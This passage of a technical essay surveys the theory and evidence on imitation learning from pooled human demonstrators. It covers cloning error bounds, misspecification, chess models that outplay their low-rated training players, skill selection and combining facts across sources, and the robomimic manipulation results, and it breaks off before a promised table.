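Ten times as much data cuts the first bound by a factor of ten but the second by a factor of only about three. The pool's full bound is somewhat larger, but the paper does not give the constant in the second term.

These are upper limits, and the typical error in this example is much smaller. Even a clone that has learned both drivers perfectly has to estimate how often to act like A. Among 1,000 trajectories drawn at random, the number from A typically differs from 500 by about 16, so the clone's return differs from ½ by about 0.016. That is a tenth of the bound, but like the bound, it shrinks only with 1/√n. The error is as likely to raise the clone's return as to lower it. This source of error disappears if the organisers collect the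 same number of trajectories from each driver, as with the six robot operators.

The slow rate depends on how much the people in the pool differ in return, and disagreement alone does not cause it. The two drivers who pass the lorry on different sides both earn a return of 1, so V and Q are always equal and σ² is zero, however much their styles differ.

### A weaker standard of success

The rate matters less than the change of comparator. With one demonstrator, the theorem guarantees that a clone with enough data performs about as well as that person. With a pool, π\* is the mixture policy, whose return is the average of the members' returns weighted by their shares of the data. We can split the shortfall against the best member into two parts:

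$$\max_i J(\pi_i) - J(\hat\pi) = \Big[\max_i J(\pi_i) - \sum_i w_i J(\pi_i)\Big] + \Big[\sum_i w_i J(\pi_i) - J(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

The theorem bounds only the second bracket, which shrinks as n grows. For A and B the first bracket is ½, and adding recordings in the same proportions does not change it. If B's share rises to 90%, the first bracket rises to 0.9. A perfect clone of that pool would satisfy the theorem but drive badly most of the time.

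The guarantee is only a lower bound on performance, so it doesn't rule out an imitator that beats the pool's average, for instance by sampling at low temperature. But the theorem doesn't imply that this will happen.

Realizability also becomes a stronger assumption, because Π has to contain the mixture and not just each person's policy. Suppose K people supply equal shares, and each follows one of 1,000 possible policies. There are then up to 1,000^K combinations, and log|Π| grows in proportion to K. For six people with a return variance of ¼, the leading term at n = 1,000 rises to about 0.37. If each added person supplies the same number of trajectories, n also grows in proportion to K and the two effects roughly cancel, so adding people who have nothing in common doesn't improve this bound. Real people have much in common, so a network can probably reuse parameters across people much as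 it does across time steps, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much this helps.

Matching the mixture can also be unnecessarily hard. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern and the second is simple to learn. An imitator with only recordings has to learn the pattern, and it needs more trajectories the more complex the pattern is. DAgger needs only a handful of episodes, because it can ignore the pattern and learn how to respond at the second step. The researchers call this example somewhat contrived, but the opening moves of a pool of demonstrators could well follow such a pattern, since they reflect the habits of everyone in the pool.

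### When no available policy matches the pool

So far Π has contained the policy that produced the data. For large pools this is doubtful, since a network may lack the memory or capacity to represent everyone. The ideal would then be an imitator about as close to the pool as the best policy in Π. Rohatgi and colleagues formalise this as

$$D^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(P^{\pi}, P^{\pi^*}) + \text{(an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows)},$$

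and study how small the factor C can be.

For next-token prediction with log loss, C grows at least in proportion to the horizon, even when no policy in Π gives extremely small probabilities to anything. If the best model has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the source of the text, the trained model's could be about 0.2 over a document of 2,000 tokens, up to a constant factor. Unlike estimation error, this error remains however many documents the developers collect.

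If policies can assign zero probability, C can be infinite. For example, one trajectory in a thousand might come from a prankster whose first word the best model gives zero probability. If that model is otherwise perfect, its squared distance from the pool is only about 0.001. But a single recording of the prankster makes its log loss infinite, so training would select any model that allows the word over it, however badly that model predicts everyone else. Language models never give a word exactly zero probability, so in practice the penalty is large but finite. Even so, a few unusual contributors can influence training more than their share of the data suggests.

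Rohatgi and colleagues develop a modified log loss that keeps C roughly proportional to H. This loss requires the demonstrator's own probabilities at each step, which another program could supply but human demonstrators could not. They also prove that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each step, including those of interactive methods, can do much better.

The data contain enough information to do better. A different estimator keeps C constant, but it compares policies through a min-max optimisation that is impractical for real models. This difficulty is provably unavoidable in part, because under a standard conjecture from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can reach a constant factor even for simple models that apply a linear function to fixed features. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, extra computation can divide the factor by any chosen constant.

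However, a large distance does not always mean a low return. On the road with ten traffic islands, the squared distance between the clone without memory and the mixture policy is 1.91, close to the maximum of 2. That clone still earns the pool's average return when rewards add up over states and actions. A small Hellinger distance guarantees a good return for every possible reward, including one for keeping to the same side throughout. A developer who cares only about additive rewards may be able to accept a policy class that scores very poorly under this theory.

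### When many answers are correct

For language models, the policy class may also be the wrong thing to restrict. A mathematics problem has a vast number of correct solutions, counting differences in wording and layout. Which one a person writes depends on habits that are hard to model, and a pool of demonstrators brings more of these habits. The rule for whether a solution is correct may be much simpler. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts no restriction on the demonstrators and instead assumes that the true reward belongs to a known finite class 𝓡 of possible marking rules. The model answers each question once, and its score is the average reward of its answers.

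Under this assumption, maximising likelihood can fail with any amount of data. A natural approach represents each marking rule by a policy that chooses uniformly among the answers the rule accepts. A small example of the kind the researchers use has one question, 20 possible answers and two marking rules. The true rule accepts 11 answers and the false rule accepts 10, with one answer accepted by both. If the demonstrator always gives the shared answer, each demonstration has probability 1/11 under the true rule's policy and 1/10 under the false rule's. Maximising likelihood therefore always selects the false rule, and the resulting policy is right only one time in ten.

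That policy class excludes the actual demonstrator, so the failure is another case of misspecification. Enlarging the class to include every way of choosing among correct answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one rule accepts only the answer 0 and another accepts both 0 and 1. If all the demonstrations are 0, both rules fit. On a question outside the training data, a likelihood maximiser may follow the more permissive rule and answer 1, since the loss favours neither choice.

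Joshi and colleagues' alternative learns from one demonstration at a time:

- Every marking rule starts with a weight of 1.
- For each question, the learner gives the answer that the greatest total weight of rules accepts.
- It then sees a demonstrated answer and discards the rules that reject it.
- It doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

The total weight never increases, because doubling adds at most the weight of the rules just discarded. Each time the learner is wrong, the true rule's weight doubles. Since that weight can't exceed the initial total |𝓡|, the learner makes at most log₂|𝓡| mistakes. With 1,000 possible rules, it makes at most nine, no matter how many questions it answers, even though it never finds out whether its answers were right.

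To turn this into a fixed policy, the researchers save the learner's state after each demonstration and pick one of these states at random for each new question. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's score is then within

$$\frac{16 \log|\mathcal R| + 12 \log(2/\delta)}{n}$$

of the best possible score, where n is the number of demonstrations. For 1,000 rules and δ = 0.05, this is 0.155 at n = 1,000 and 0.0155 at n = 10,000.

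The answers from a pool of demonstrators need not come from a fixed policy. A different person may answer each question, and may choose the answer after seeing the previous ones, as long as every answer is correct. The bound doesn't depend on the number of people or the number of correct answers, and it avoids the growth in log|Π| that comes from modelling each person's habits.

The result is hard to use at present. A direct implementation must keep a weight for every rule in 𝓡, and for a neural network the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues also leave open which class of rules would suit real language models. The guarantee covers only correctness, so someone who wants the ring-road model to write letters in proportion to local opinion still needs to match the distribution. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a single comprehensive answer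 is often better when people disagree, which may be true for an assistant but not for a model meant to represent a population.

Cloning remains a reasonable method for a pool of perfect demonstrators if Π contains the mixture. Joshi and colleagues prove that maximising likelihood then falls short by at most 6 log(2|Π|/δ)/n, even if the demonstrators vary their answers at random. This agrees with the lorry example, in which disagreement between equally good people did not cause the slow rate.

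### Imperfect demonstrators and several attempts

The slow rate returns when demonstrators are sometimes wrong, as real contributors are. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) keeps the assumption of a finite reward class but allows demonstrators of any quality. It again compares the learner with the demonstrator's average score. With one answer per question, a learner may need a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of that score.

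For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, 52% of the pool give the correct one, and the learner doesn't know which one that is. Guessing at random scores 0.50, so to come within 0.01 of the pool's 0.52, the learner must find out which answer is more common. This takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations because the majority is so small.

If the learner can return both answers and only the better one counts, it has nothing to estimate and scores 1. Chakraborty and Ma prove that the same improvement holds in general. With k ≥ 2 answers, there is a learner whose best answer scores within

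$$\frac{3\log|\mathcal R|}{n \log k} + \frac{3\log(1/\delta) + 1}{n}$$

of the demonstrator's average, whatever the demonstrator's quality. For 1,000 rules, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.040 with two answers and 0.019 with ten. Most of the benefit comes from allowing a second answer, which changes the required number of demonstrations from the order of 1/ε² to 1/ε.

The comparison is uneven because the learner has k attempts and the demonstrator has one. It is most relevant when someone can easily check the answers, for example by running a program's tests. Without such a check, the user has to find out which answer is correct, so the difficulty moves from training to use.

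People in a pool may also have different standards, so no single marking rule is the true one. One reader may want a short explanation where another wants every step. Chakraborty and Ma consider a stricter requirement, that one policy match the demonstrator's average under every rule in 𝓡 at once. The rate is still 1/ε, and with two answers and the same numbers as before, the bound rises only to about 0.061. Increasing k further may not help much, because they prove that when the required accuracy is high, a learner can need a number of demonstrations proportional to log|𝓡| for any k. Both results concern single questions with a known class of rules and do not cover an ordinary language model trained on log loss.

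### When actions are continuous

None of the Hellinger-based guarantees transfer directly to steering angles or joint positions. If a deterministic demonstrator steers at 0.500 and the clone at 0.501, their action distributions don't overlap, and D² is 2, its maximum. A finite set of recordings can't determine a real number exactly, so no amount of training guarantees a small D². Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this problem is more than a technicality.

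"The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous" studies one smooth, deterministic demonstrator in a stable system, where the effect of any small disturbance dies away exponentially fast. The paper shows that even in this seemingly easy case, there are tasks in which every smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in use that is exponentially larger, as a function of the number of steps H, than the error a learner can achieve on the demonstrator's own states. For example, a deviation that grows by 10% per step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Adding the same random noise in every state does not help the imitator.

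The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Both systems are stable if left alone, and each stays stable under its own demonstrator. But either demonstrator's reactions would destabilise the other system, and the imitator can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe but wouldn't reproduce the demonstrations. Any smooth policy that does reproduce them destabilises one of the two systems.

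The theorem is about worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' clones did well on a walking task with continuous actions. In simulations of a hard case, ordinary cloning with squared error accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. Doing nothing still beat all the learned policies in the end. Since this demonstrator had only one way of acting, diffusion and chunking must have benefits besides representing several ways of acting. Pan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from robot benchmarks.

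Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that simple cloning avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrator is smooth, keeps the system stable, and visits a sufficiently spread-out range of states. Pooling demonstrators might help meet the last condition, because different people make different small deviations and recover from them. The theorem does not prove this, however, because it covers one smooth demonstrator, and a pool in which some people pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right does not act smoothly there.

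Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, address that kind of split directly. Their demonstrator's actions may be random and depend on the past, and the demonstrator may pass an obstacle on either side, so the setting can describe a pool of demonstrators. They assume that the robot has low-level controllers that pull it back towards a demonstrated path after a small deviation, rather than making assumptions about how people act. The imitator is a generative model, such as a diffusion policy, that predicts short sequences of these controllers. During training, the researchers add a little noise to the states but leave the target actions unchanged, and they add the same kind of noise when the robot acts.

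Without the noise, a tiny change in position near the boundary between the two routes could completely change the policy's choice. The noise makes the probability of going left change gradually with position, while each choice still follows one route or the other. The controllers then keep the robot close to the chosen route.

Under these conditions, at each time step, the probability that the imitator's path differs from a demonstrator's by at least ε is at most a constant times

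$$H\varepsilon + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{h} \mathbb E\,[W_h].$$

This compares the paths after pairing them as closely as possible. $W_h$ is the Wasserstein distance between the demonstrator's and the imitator's action distributions at step h. It measures the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so steering at 0.501 instead of 0.500 counts as an error of 0.001 rather than a complete mismatch. Errors add up over the steps but do not grow exponentially.

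In a simulated drone task, a policy trained on a single trajectory with stabilising controllers and noise could outperform one trained on ten trajectories without either, although its results varied a lot. Robots that accept target positions as commands often have suitable controllers built in. For other systems, building them may require a simulator with known dynamics. The theory also assumes that the policy receives the full physical state and the time elapsed in the task, while most real robots use camera images and have no time input.

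For a pool of demonstrators, the guarantee is again about averages. The imitator has to match where the demonstrators are at each moment, but it doesn't have to follow any one of them from start to finish. An imitator that switched sides from one traffic island to the next could satisfy the guarantee. Block and colleagues guarantee a match over longer stretches of behaviour only under stronger conditions, which they show to be necessary.

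## How an imitator can outperform everyone it learned from

The guarantees for pooled data only set a lower limit near the average demonstrator's score, and some imitators do much better. Zhang and colleagues use the term *transcendence* for an imitator earning a higher average reward than its best demonstrator. They prove that exact imitation can't achieve this when every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question. An imitator can still achieve it by giving the most probable answer instead of sampling, or by learning from people who mostly write about what they know.

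### Why exact imitation isn't enough

Let x be an input, such as a question or a chess position, y an answer, and r(x, y) its reward. J(π) is the average reward of policy π over a set of test inputs. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, one of k demonstrators, drawn at random, supplies each training answer. The imitator has unlimited data and can represent any distribution, so log loss leads it to the average of the demonstrators' policies:

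$$\bar\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(y \mid x).$$

If it samples its answers from this distribution, it earns

$$J(\bar\pi) = \mathbb E_x \sum_y \bar\pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J(\pi_i) \le \max_i J(\pi_i),$$

because an average can't exceed its largest term. The two sides are equal only if all the demonstrators are equally good. This is the average-return result for pooled demonstrators, applied to single questions. It holds for any choice of test inputs, since every demonstrator has the same weight on all of them.

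The proof assumes that the imitator draws its answer at random from π̄ and that a demonstrator's weight doesn't depend on the question, but both assumptions often fail in practice.

The sampling assumption fails for numerical estimates, for example. Suppose two towns are 100 kilometres apart, and one person estimates 90 while another estimates 120. A model trained on both estimates to minimise squared error predicts 105, which is closer than either. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists this kind of noise first among five reasons why an imitator could outperform people. But the average doesn't always beat the best person. If the estimates are 90 and 96, both are too low, and the average of 93 is less accurate than 96.

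### Lowering the temperature to take a vote

There is no useful average of two chess moves or two words, but a lower sampling temperature can also cancel out errors. At temperature τ, the imitator gives answer y with probability

$$\pi_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\bar\pi(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} \bar\pi(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At τ = 1 this is π̄ itself. A lower τ increases the share of the most probable answer.

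Suppose a chess position has seven legal moves, and every demonstrator picks the best one 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. At temperature 1, the imitator picks the best move as often as each demonstrator does. Now suppose the pool as a whole picks one tempting mistake 45% of the time, the best move 40% of the time and each of the other five moves 3% of the time.

| Temperature | Best move chosen, scattered mistakes | Best move chosen, one shared mistake |
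|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 24% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

When demonstrators make different mistakes, a low temperature removes them all. When many of them make the same mistake, lowering the temperature a little helps slightly by removing the rare errors, but lowering it further makes the imitator repeat the shared mistake every time. More data from the same kind of people would not change this.

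In effect, the demonstrators vote on which move to play. Each splits one vote among the moves in proportion to how often they would play them, and the move with the largest total wins, even with less than half the votes. On their institute's website, Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who plays whichever move an auditorium of weak players shouts loudest.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator outperforms every demonstrator at all sufficiently low sampling temperatures if and only if always giving its most probable answer beats the best demonstrator on average. That answer can therefore be wrong in some positions, as long as the imitator gains enough in the others.

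Lowering the temperature can let a model outperform its demonstrator even when it learned from only one. Zhang and colleagues consider a player who picks a move uniformly at random with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best move. With seven moves and ρ = 0.7, this player picks the best move 40% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, as in the first example. A model trained on this player's games would therefore play perfectly at low temperature.

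A player who keeps making the same mistake is harder to correct. Suppose player A chooses a particular bad move 55% of the time and the best move 45% of the time. A low-temperature copy of A makes A's mistake every time. Now suppose player B also finds the best move 45% of the time but otherwise makes a different mistake. If the two players are pooled equally, the best move has 45% of the probability and each mistake has 27.5%. A low-temperature copy of the pool therefore always chooses the best move, although both players were wrong more often than right.

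Zhang and colleagues confirmed the role of variety in a small simulation. They made five classifiers by adding random errors to a correct one, then labelled each training example with one of the five. A model trained on 10,000 of these labels outperformed the best of the five classifiers when they differed a lot and the temperature was low. They also found that several language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures. This supports the idea that a low temperature removes errors, but it doesn't show transcendence, because nobody measured how well the people who wrote the training text would have done.

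### Chess models trained on weak players

Chess allows a more realistic test because players have ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from Lichess, using an archive of about a billion games from January to October 2023. Each model's training data had a maximum player rating of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a game's written record. They received no ratings, rules or picture of the board, and nothing stopped them from proposing illegal moves.

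Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model with a cap of 1500 finished close to its cap and did not transcend.

To find out what the lower temperature changed, the researchers took 100 games that the weakest-trained model played at temperature 0.001. In each position, they compared the model's move with 100 moves it might have made at temperature 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

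| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is in Stockfish's top three | Move is in Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The gain averaged only about two percentage points per move, but the model makes about 38 moves in a game, and in some positions the gain was above five points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low temperature helps mainly in a few important positions. This fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then making a serious blunder.

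A low temperature may also help indirectly, because a model that avoids an early blunder is less likely to predict a weak player's moves for the rest of the game. This effect could not make the model better than the best player in its data, so the rest of the improvement must still come from the vote.

The models' ratings are approximate. Zhang and colleagues estimated the strength of the three Stockfish levels used as opponents by having Stockfish play several hundred games on Lichess against the Maia bots, networks that imitate human players of particular strengths. The estimates were 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of 45 to 59 points. All three opponents were therefore stronger than the models. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 would score about 36% against the first level, 9% against the second and 2% against the third, so most of the information about a model's strength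 comes from only 100 games against the first. A model also lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, which can lower its rating for reasons unrelated to its judgement. The paper gives the rating of the model trained on the weakest players as around 1500 in one passage and about 1450 in another.

None of this could plausibly explain a rise from 1000 to 1450. The rise from 1300 to 1500 is less certain, because a rating earned against a chess program may not match one earned against people. But an earlier model supports the general finding. Zhang and colleagues report that the first Maia bot learned only from players rated between 1100 and 1200, yet consistently plays at about 1500. Its network is of a different kind from theirs, so transcendence in chess doesn't depend on their design.

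The reason the third model failed is less clear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked variety. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble an error-prone player rated 2000. To check, they sampled a million games from each training set and measured how varied the moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The variety fell as the rating cap rose, which supports their explanation. But most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the measure leaves out much of the middle of the game.

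Alternatively, a network of this size may be unable to play above a rating of 1500 without the board position as input. All three models finished near that rating, as we would expect if the network were the limit. Training the same network on much stronger players would help separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report no such model.

Two later studies support the general claim that a crowd needs variety, though they combine the answers of trained models rather than pooling training data. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small language models into groups of three to estimate the number of disks in a jar and to review research papers. Discussion made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of copies of one model. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from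 15 language models and found that trained methods of combining them were more accurate than any single model. Douven stresses that such gains depend on errors being only weakly correlated. Among human forecasters, simple averages are often only modestly better than a randomly chosen member of the crowd.

### Sources that know different things

Nobody can tell exactly what each real player knew, so Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, created artificial sources whose knowledge they controlled. They started from a network of facts with a realistic structure and replaced all the names with invented ones, so that a language model couldn't have learned the answers in earlier training. They gave each source its own version of the facts, some correct and some false, and generated short paragraphs from it in sentences such as "The founder of X is Y". They then fine-tuned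 GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on all the paragraphs and tested how well it completed the true facts.

In a test of voting, called *skill denoising*, 100 sources each knew a random 20% of the facts. The model completed over 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0, but was only about as accurate as a single source at temperature 1. For a typical fact, about 20 sources give the right answer, which wins because the other 80 spread their votes over many wrong ones. If there were only three wrong answers, each would get about 27 votes and the right answer would lose.

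People who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, and a vote can't correct those. An imitator can still beat all its sources if people write mostly about what they know, which Abreu and colleagues call *skill selection*. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test split evenly between the two subjects, each would score 60%.

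Now suppose that both write the same amount, and that 80% of what each of them writes is about their own field. The lawyer then supplies 80% of the legal answers in the pool. At temperature 1, the imitator answers a legal question correctly with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78,$$

and the same holds for cryptography. It scores 78% on the test and beats both people without lowering the temperature. If both wrote equally about the two fields, it would score 60%. If each wrote mainly about the other's field, in the same 80–20 proportion, it would score only 42%.

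This doesn't contradict the average-return result, because the two people answer different questions. The lawyer's recorded answers are 78% correct because 80% of them are about law, and the cryptographer's are also 78% correct because 80% are about cryptography. The imitator's score is the average of these two figures, as the result requires. It exceeds only the 60% that each person would score on the whole test. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question.

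The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let $r_A(x)$ be A's average reward on question x and $g_A(x)$ the share of the pool's answers to x that A wrote, and define $r_B$ and $g_B$ in the same way. The imitator earns $g_A r_A + g_B r_B$ on that question. Subtracting $r_A$ and averaging over the test shows that the imitator beats A if

$$\mathbb E_x\big[g_B(x)\,(r_B(x) - r_A(x))\big] > 0,$$

and it beats B if the same is true with A and B exchanged. Adding the two conditions gives Abreu and colleagues' theorem, which states that transcendence requires

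$$\mathbb E_x\big[(r_A(x) - r_B(x))\,(g_A(x) - g_B(x))\big] > 0.$$

For an imitator to outperform everyone it learned from, whoever is better at a question must tend to write more of the answers to it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If A is right 90% of the time on every subject, B is right 30% of the time, and A writes 80% of the answers on every subject, the condition holds, but the imitator scores 78% and A scores 90%.

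Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing their facts into 5,000 clusters and giving each source different areas of expertise. A source mentioned a fact with probability αs + (1 − α), where s is its accuracy in that cluster and α controls how strongly it favours topics it knows. With enough sources, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose with α, but they tried only values from 0.8 to 1. Even at 0.8, a source was five times as likely to mention a fact from a cluster it knew perfectly as one from a cluster it knew nothing about.

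Cunningham points out that the people who write the most about subjects such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience may be the least accurate. When asked about the characteristics of Virgos in October 2023, GPT-4 listed them as if they were facts. It had learned from people who choose to write about astrology, so it answered as they would, although the average person might have been more sceptical.

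### Combining facts from different sources

Voting and selection work only if at least some sources know the answer. Abreu and colleagues also studied questions that no source could answer alone, and call success on these *skill generalization*. For example, one source may know who founded a company and another may know where that person was born, but neither can say where the company's founder was born.

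The one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 was trained on single facts from all the sources. The training data also included 80,000 two-step facts that lay within one source's expertise, to teach the model the form of a two-step question. On new questions that required facts from two different sources, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for shortcuts such as always naming the most common birthplace. The model had learned nearly all of the single facts, so its main difficulty was combining them.

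Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples. Abreu and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple solutions. With enough examples, they argue, a general rule for chaining two facts is simpler than memorising every pair. But developers can't keep adding examples, because each source can supply only a limited number of two-step facts. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised accuracy to 37%, while rewording the two-step examples had no effect.

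Letting the model write out the intermediate step helped much more, raising accuracy to over 60%. The model could first name the founder and then answer a separate question about that person's birthplace. For each question, at least one source had the answer, so the model only had to select the right source instead of generalising.

Answering even a third of these questions differs from correcting individual sources' mistakes, because a vote among the sources could not have produced the answers. The result is still modest, since anyone who had read both sources could have combined the facts. The facts were also artificial and followed fixed sentence patterns, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary text.

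### Whether imitation stops at human level

People who disagree about whether an imitator can become "superhuman" often have different standards in mind. Cunningham distinguishes four:

- *Weak*: the imitator's error is no larger than the average person's error.
- *Medium*: its error is no larger than that of the average of everyone's answers.
- *Strong*: its error is no larger than the best person's error over the whole test.
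- *Super-strong*: its error is no larger than that of whichever person does best on each separate question.

Transcendence is essentially the strong standard. The imitator in the lawyer and cryptographer example meets it but not the super-strong standard, because it answers 78% of legal questions correctly and the lawyer answers 90%. Cunningham argues that voting and specialisation can't meet the super-strong standard, and that an imitator would need something else, such as a way to combine what different people know.

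A toy model in the same essay shows how such a combination could work. Each answer is a sum of three hidden numbers, with plus or minus signs that depend on the question. Suppose the numbers are 7, 2 and 3. Person A learns the totals of 7 + 2 + 3 and 7 − 2 + 3, which are 12 and 8, but not the numbers themselves. From these, A can work out that the second number is 2, but can't separate the first from the third. Person B learns the totals of 7 + 2 + 3 and 7 + 2 − 3, which are 12 and 6, and can work out only that the third number is 3. Neither can answer the new question 7 − 2 − 3. An imitator trained on both people's records can, by adding A's 8 to B's 6 and subtracting the 12 they both saw, which gives 2.

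This works because A and B record only what they observed. Suppose they also write down guesses about everything else. A knows that the first and third numbers add up to 10 and guesses 5 for each, while B knows that the first and second add up to 9 and guesses 4.5 for each. Cunningham conjectures that the imitator would then learn the average of their beliefs. On the question that A had correctly answered with 8, B guesses 3, so the imitator would answer 5.5, losing some of what A knew. It would also lose the ability to combine A's knowledge with B's. On the new question, A and B guess −2 and −3, so it would answer −2.5 instead of 2.

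An imitator could also learn patterns that people have missed. Cunningham imagines a language model trained on astronomical records that contain an undiscovered cycle. If someone asks where Venus will be on a certain date, the model should answer as an astronomer would, errors included. But if someone gives it the start of an observation report for that date, it should predict what the astronomer will actually see. The prompt therefore determines whether the model's answer reflects the cycle. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear example of this in a real language model. The last of Cunningham's five reasons is that people can recognise good work they couldn't produce. This matters mostly when developers train on people's judgements as well as their actions.

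Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer can choose 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633, 89, 97". A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Similarly, scientists write up results they have already seen, while the model has to anticipate them. Log loss keeps falling as the model gets better at such predictions, so the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level.

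Zhang and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this argument. Whoever wrote the list always gave the correct factors, so a model that factors 8,633 matches the recorded performance but doesn't transcend it. The writer might have been unable to factor the number if they hadn't chosen the primes. This is also a case of hidden context, but here the model can in principle compute the missing fact from the prompt. Imitating what people wrote down can therefore allow a model to perform much better than those people could have with the same information.

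The argument doesn't show how close a real network will come to that ceiling, and Yudkowsky concedes that a GPT model would fail with large primes. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* object to its claim that the training task is harder than being a human, because they think this compares a task with a level of ability. People also face prediction tasks that they perform imperfectly, such as predicting what they will see next. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes people as predictors of their next sensation. A task with no upper limit on skill is therefore not unusual, and having one doesn't make the learner superhuman. Others correctly defend Yudkowsky on the narrower point that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability.

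A model with superhuman ability to predict people wouldn't necessarily perform better than they do. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows a person so well that she can reproduce that person's mistakes. At temperature 1, an ideal imitator of weak chess players blunders as often as they do, even if it could find better moves. A "skill vector" improved the play of Karvonen's chess network, a small example of ability that ordinary sampling did not fully use.

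Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach, or that it is capable of new abstract reasoning. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a commentary on the chess paper, reaches the same conclusion. It compares the effect to Francis Galton's example of a crowd guessing the weight of an ox at a fair, and describes the model as a way of extracting knowledge that the players already had as a group. One reader of the commentary asked what happens when the common view is wrong. In that case, as the example with the shared mistake shows, a low temperature makes the model repeat the error every time.

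This caution applies to voting, but it is harder to apply to the two-step questions, where the model gave answers that no source had, or to Yudkowsky's examples, where the missing information has to come from computation. Current language models can't show how far imitation alone could go in these cases, because developers also train them with human feedback and other methods besides predicting what people wrote.

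## Weighting, filtering and labelling demonstrators

A developer who knows or can estimate which demonstrators are good can give them more weight, remove poor recordings, or label each recording with its quality and set the label to a high value when running the trained model. These methods are meant to close the gap between the pool's average return and its best member's, which more data of the same kind leaves unchanged.

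### What mixed skill costs a robot

The most widely used comparison, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), usually called robomimic, trained the same algorithms on two sets of demonstrations. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task for the first set, and the six operators of varying skill described earlier recorded 300 for the second. The table gives success rates in simulation for plain cloning, which uses only the current state, and for cloning with a recurrent network, which also uses information from earlier steps. Both received the exact positions of the objects.

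| Task | Plain cloning, one operator | Plain cloning, six operators | With memory, one operator | With memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a can in a bin | 95.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17.3% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% |

The mixed pool never did better, although it contained 50% more demonstrations. Memory reduced the loss on the nut task from 26 points to 6. It helped less when the robot worked from camera images, where success on the hammer task fell from 72.0% to 42.0% even with memory. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported the best version of each policy found during training. Choosing a version without testing it in the simulator made results at least 10% worse in relative terms.

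The average-return result can't explain these losses. All 300 demonstrations per task succeeded, so an ideal clone of the six operators would succeed every time too. The less skilled operators' recordings must therefore be harder to learn from. These operators also took longer to finish the task, and since each test had a time limit, a slow imitator could fail by running out of time.

To find out how much skill matters, the researchers divided the six operators into pairs. Each pair supplied 100 demonstrations. These are the results for the nut task, with the single experienced operator in the last row:

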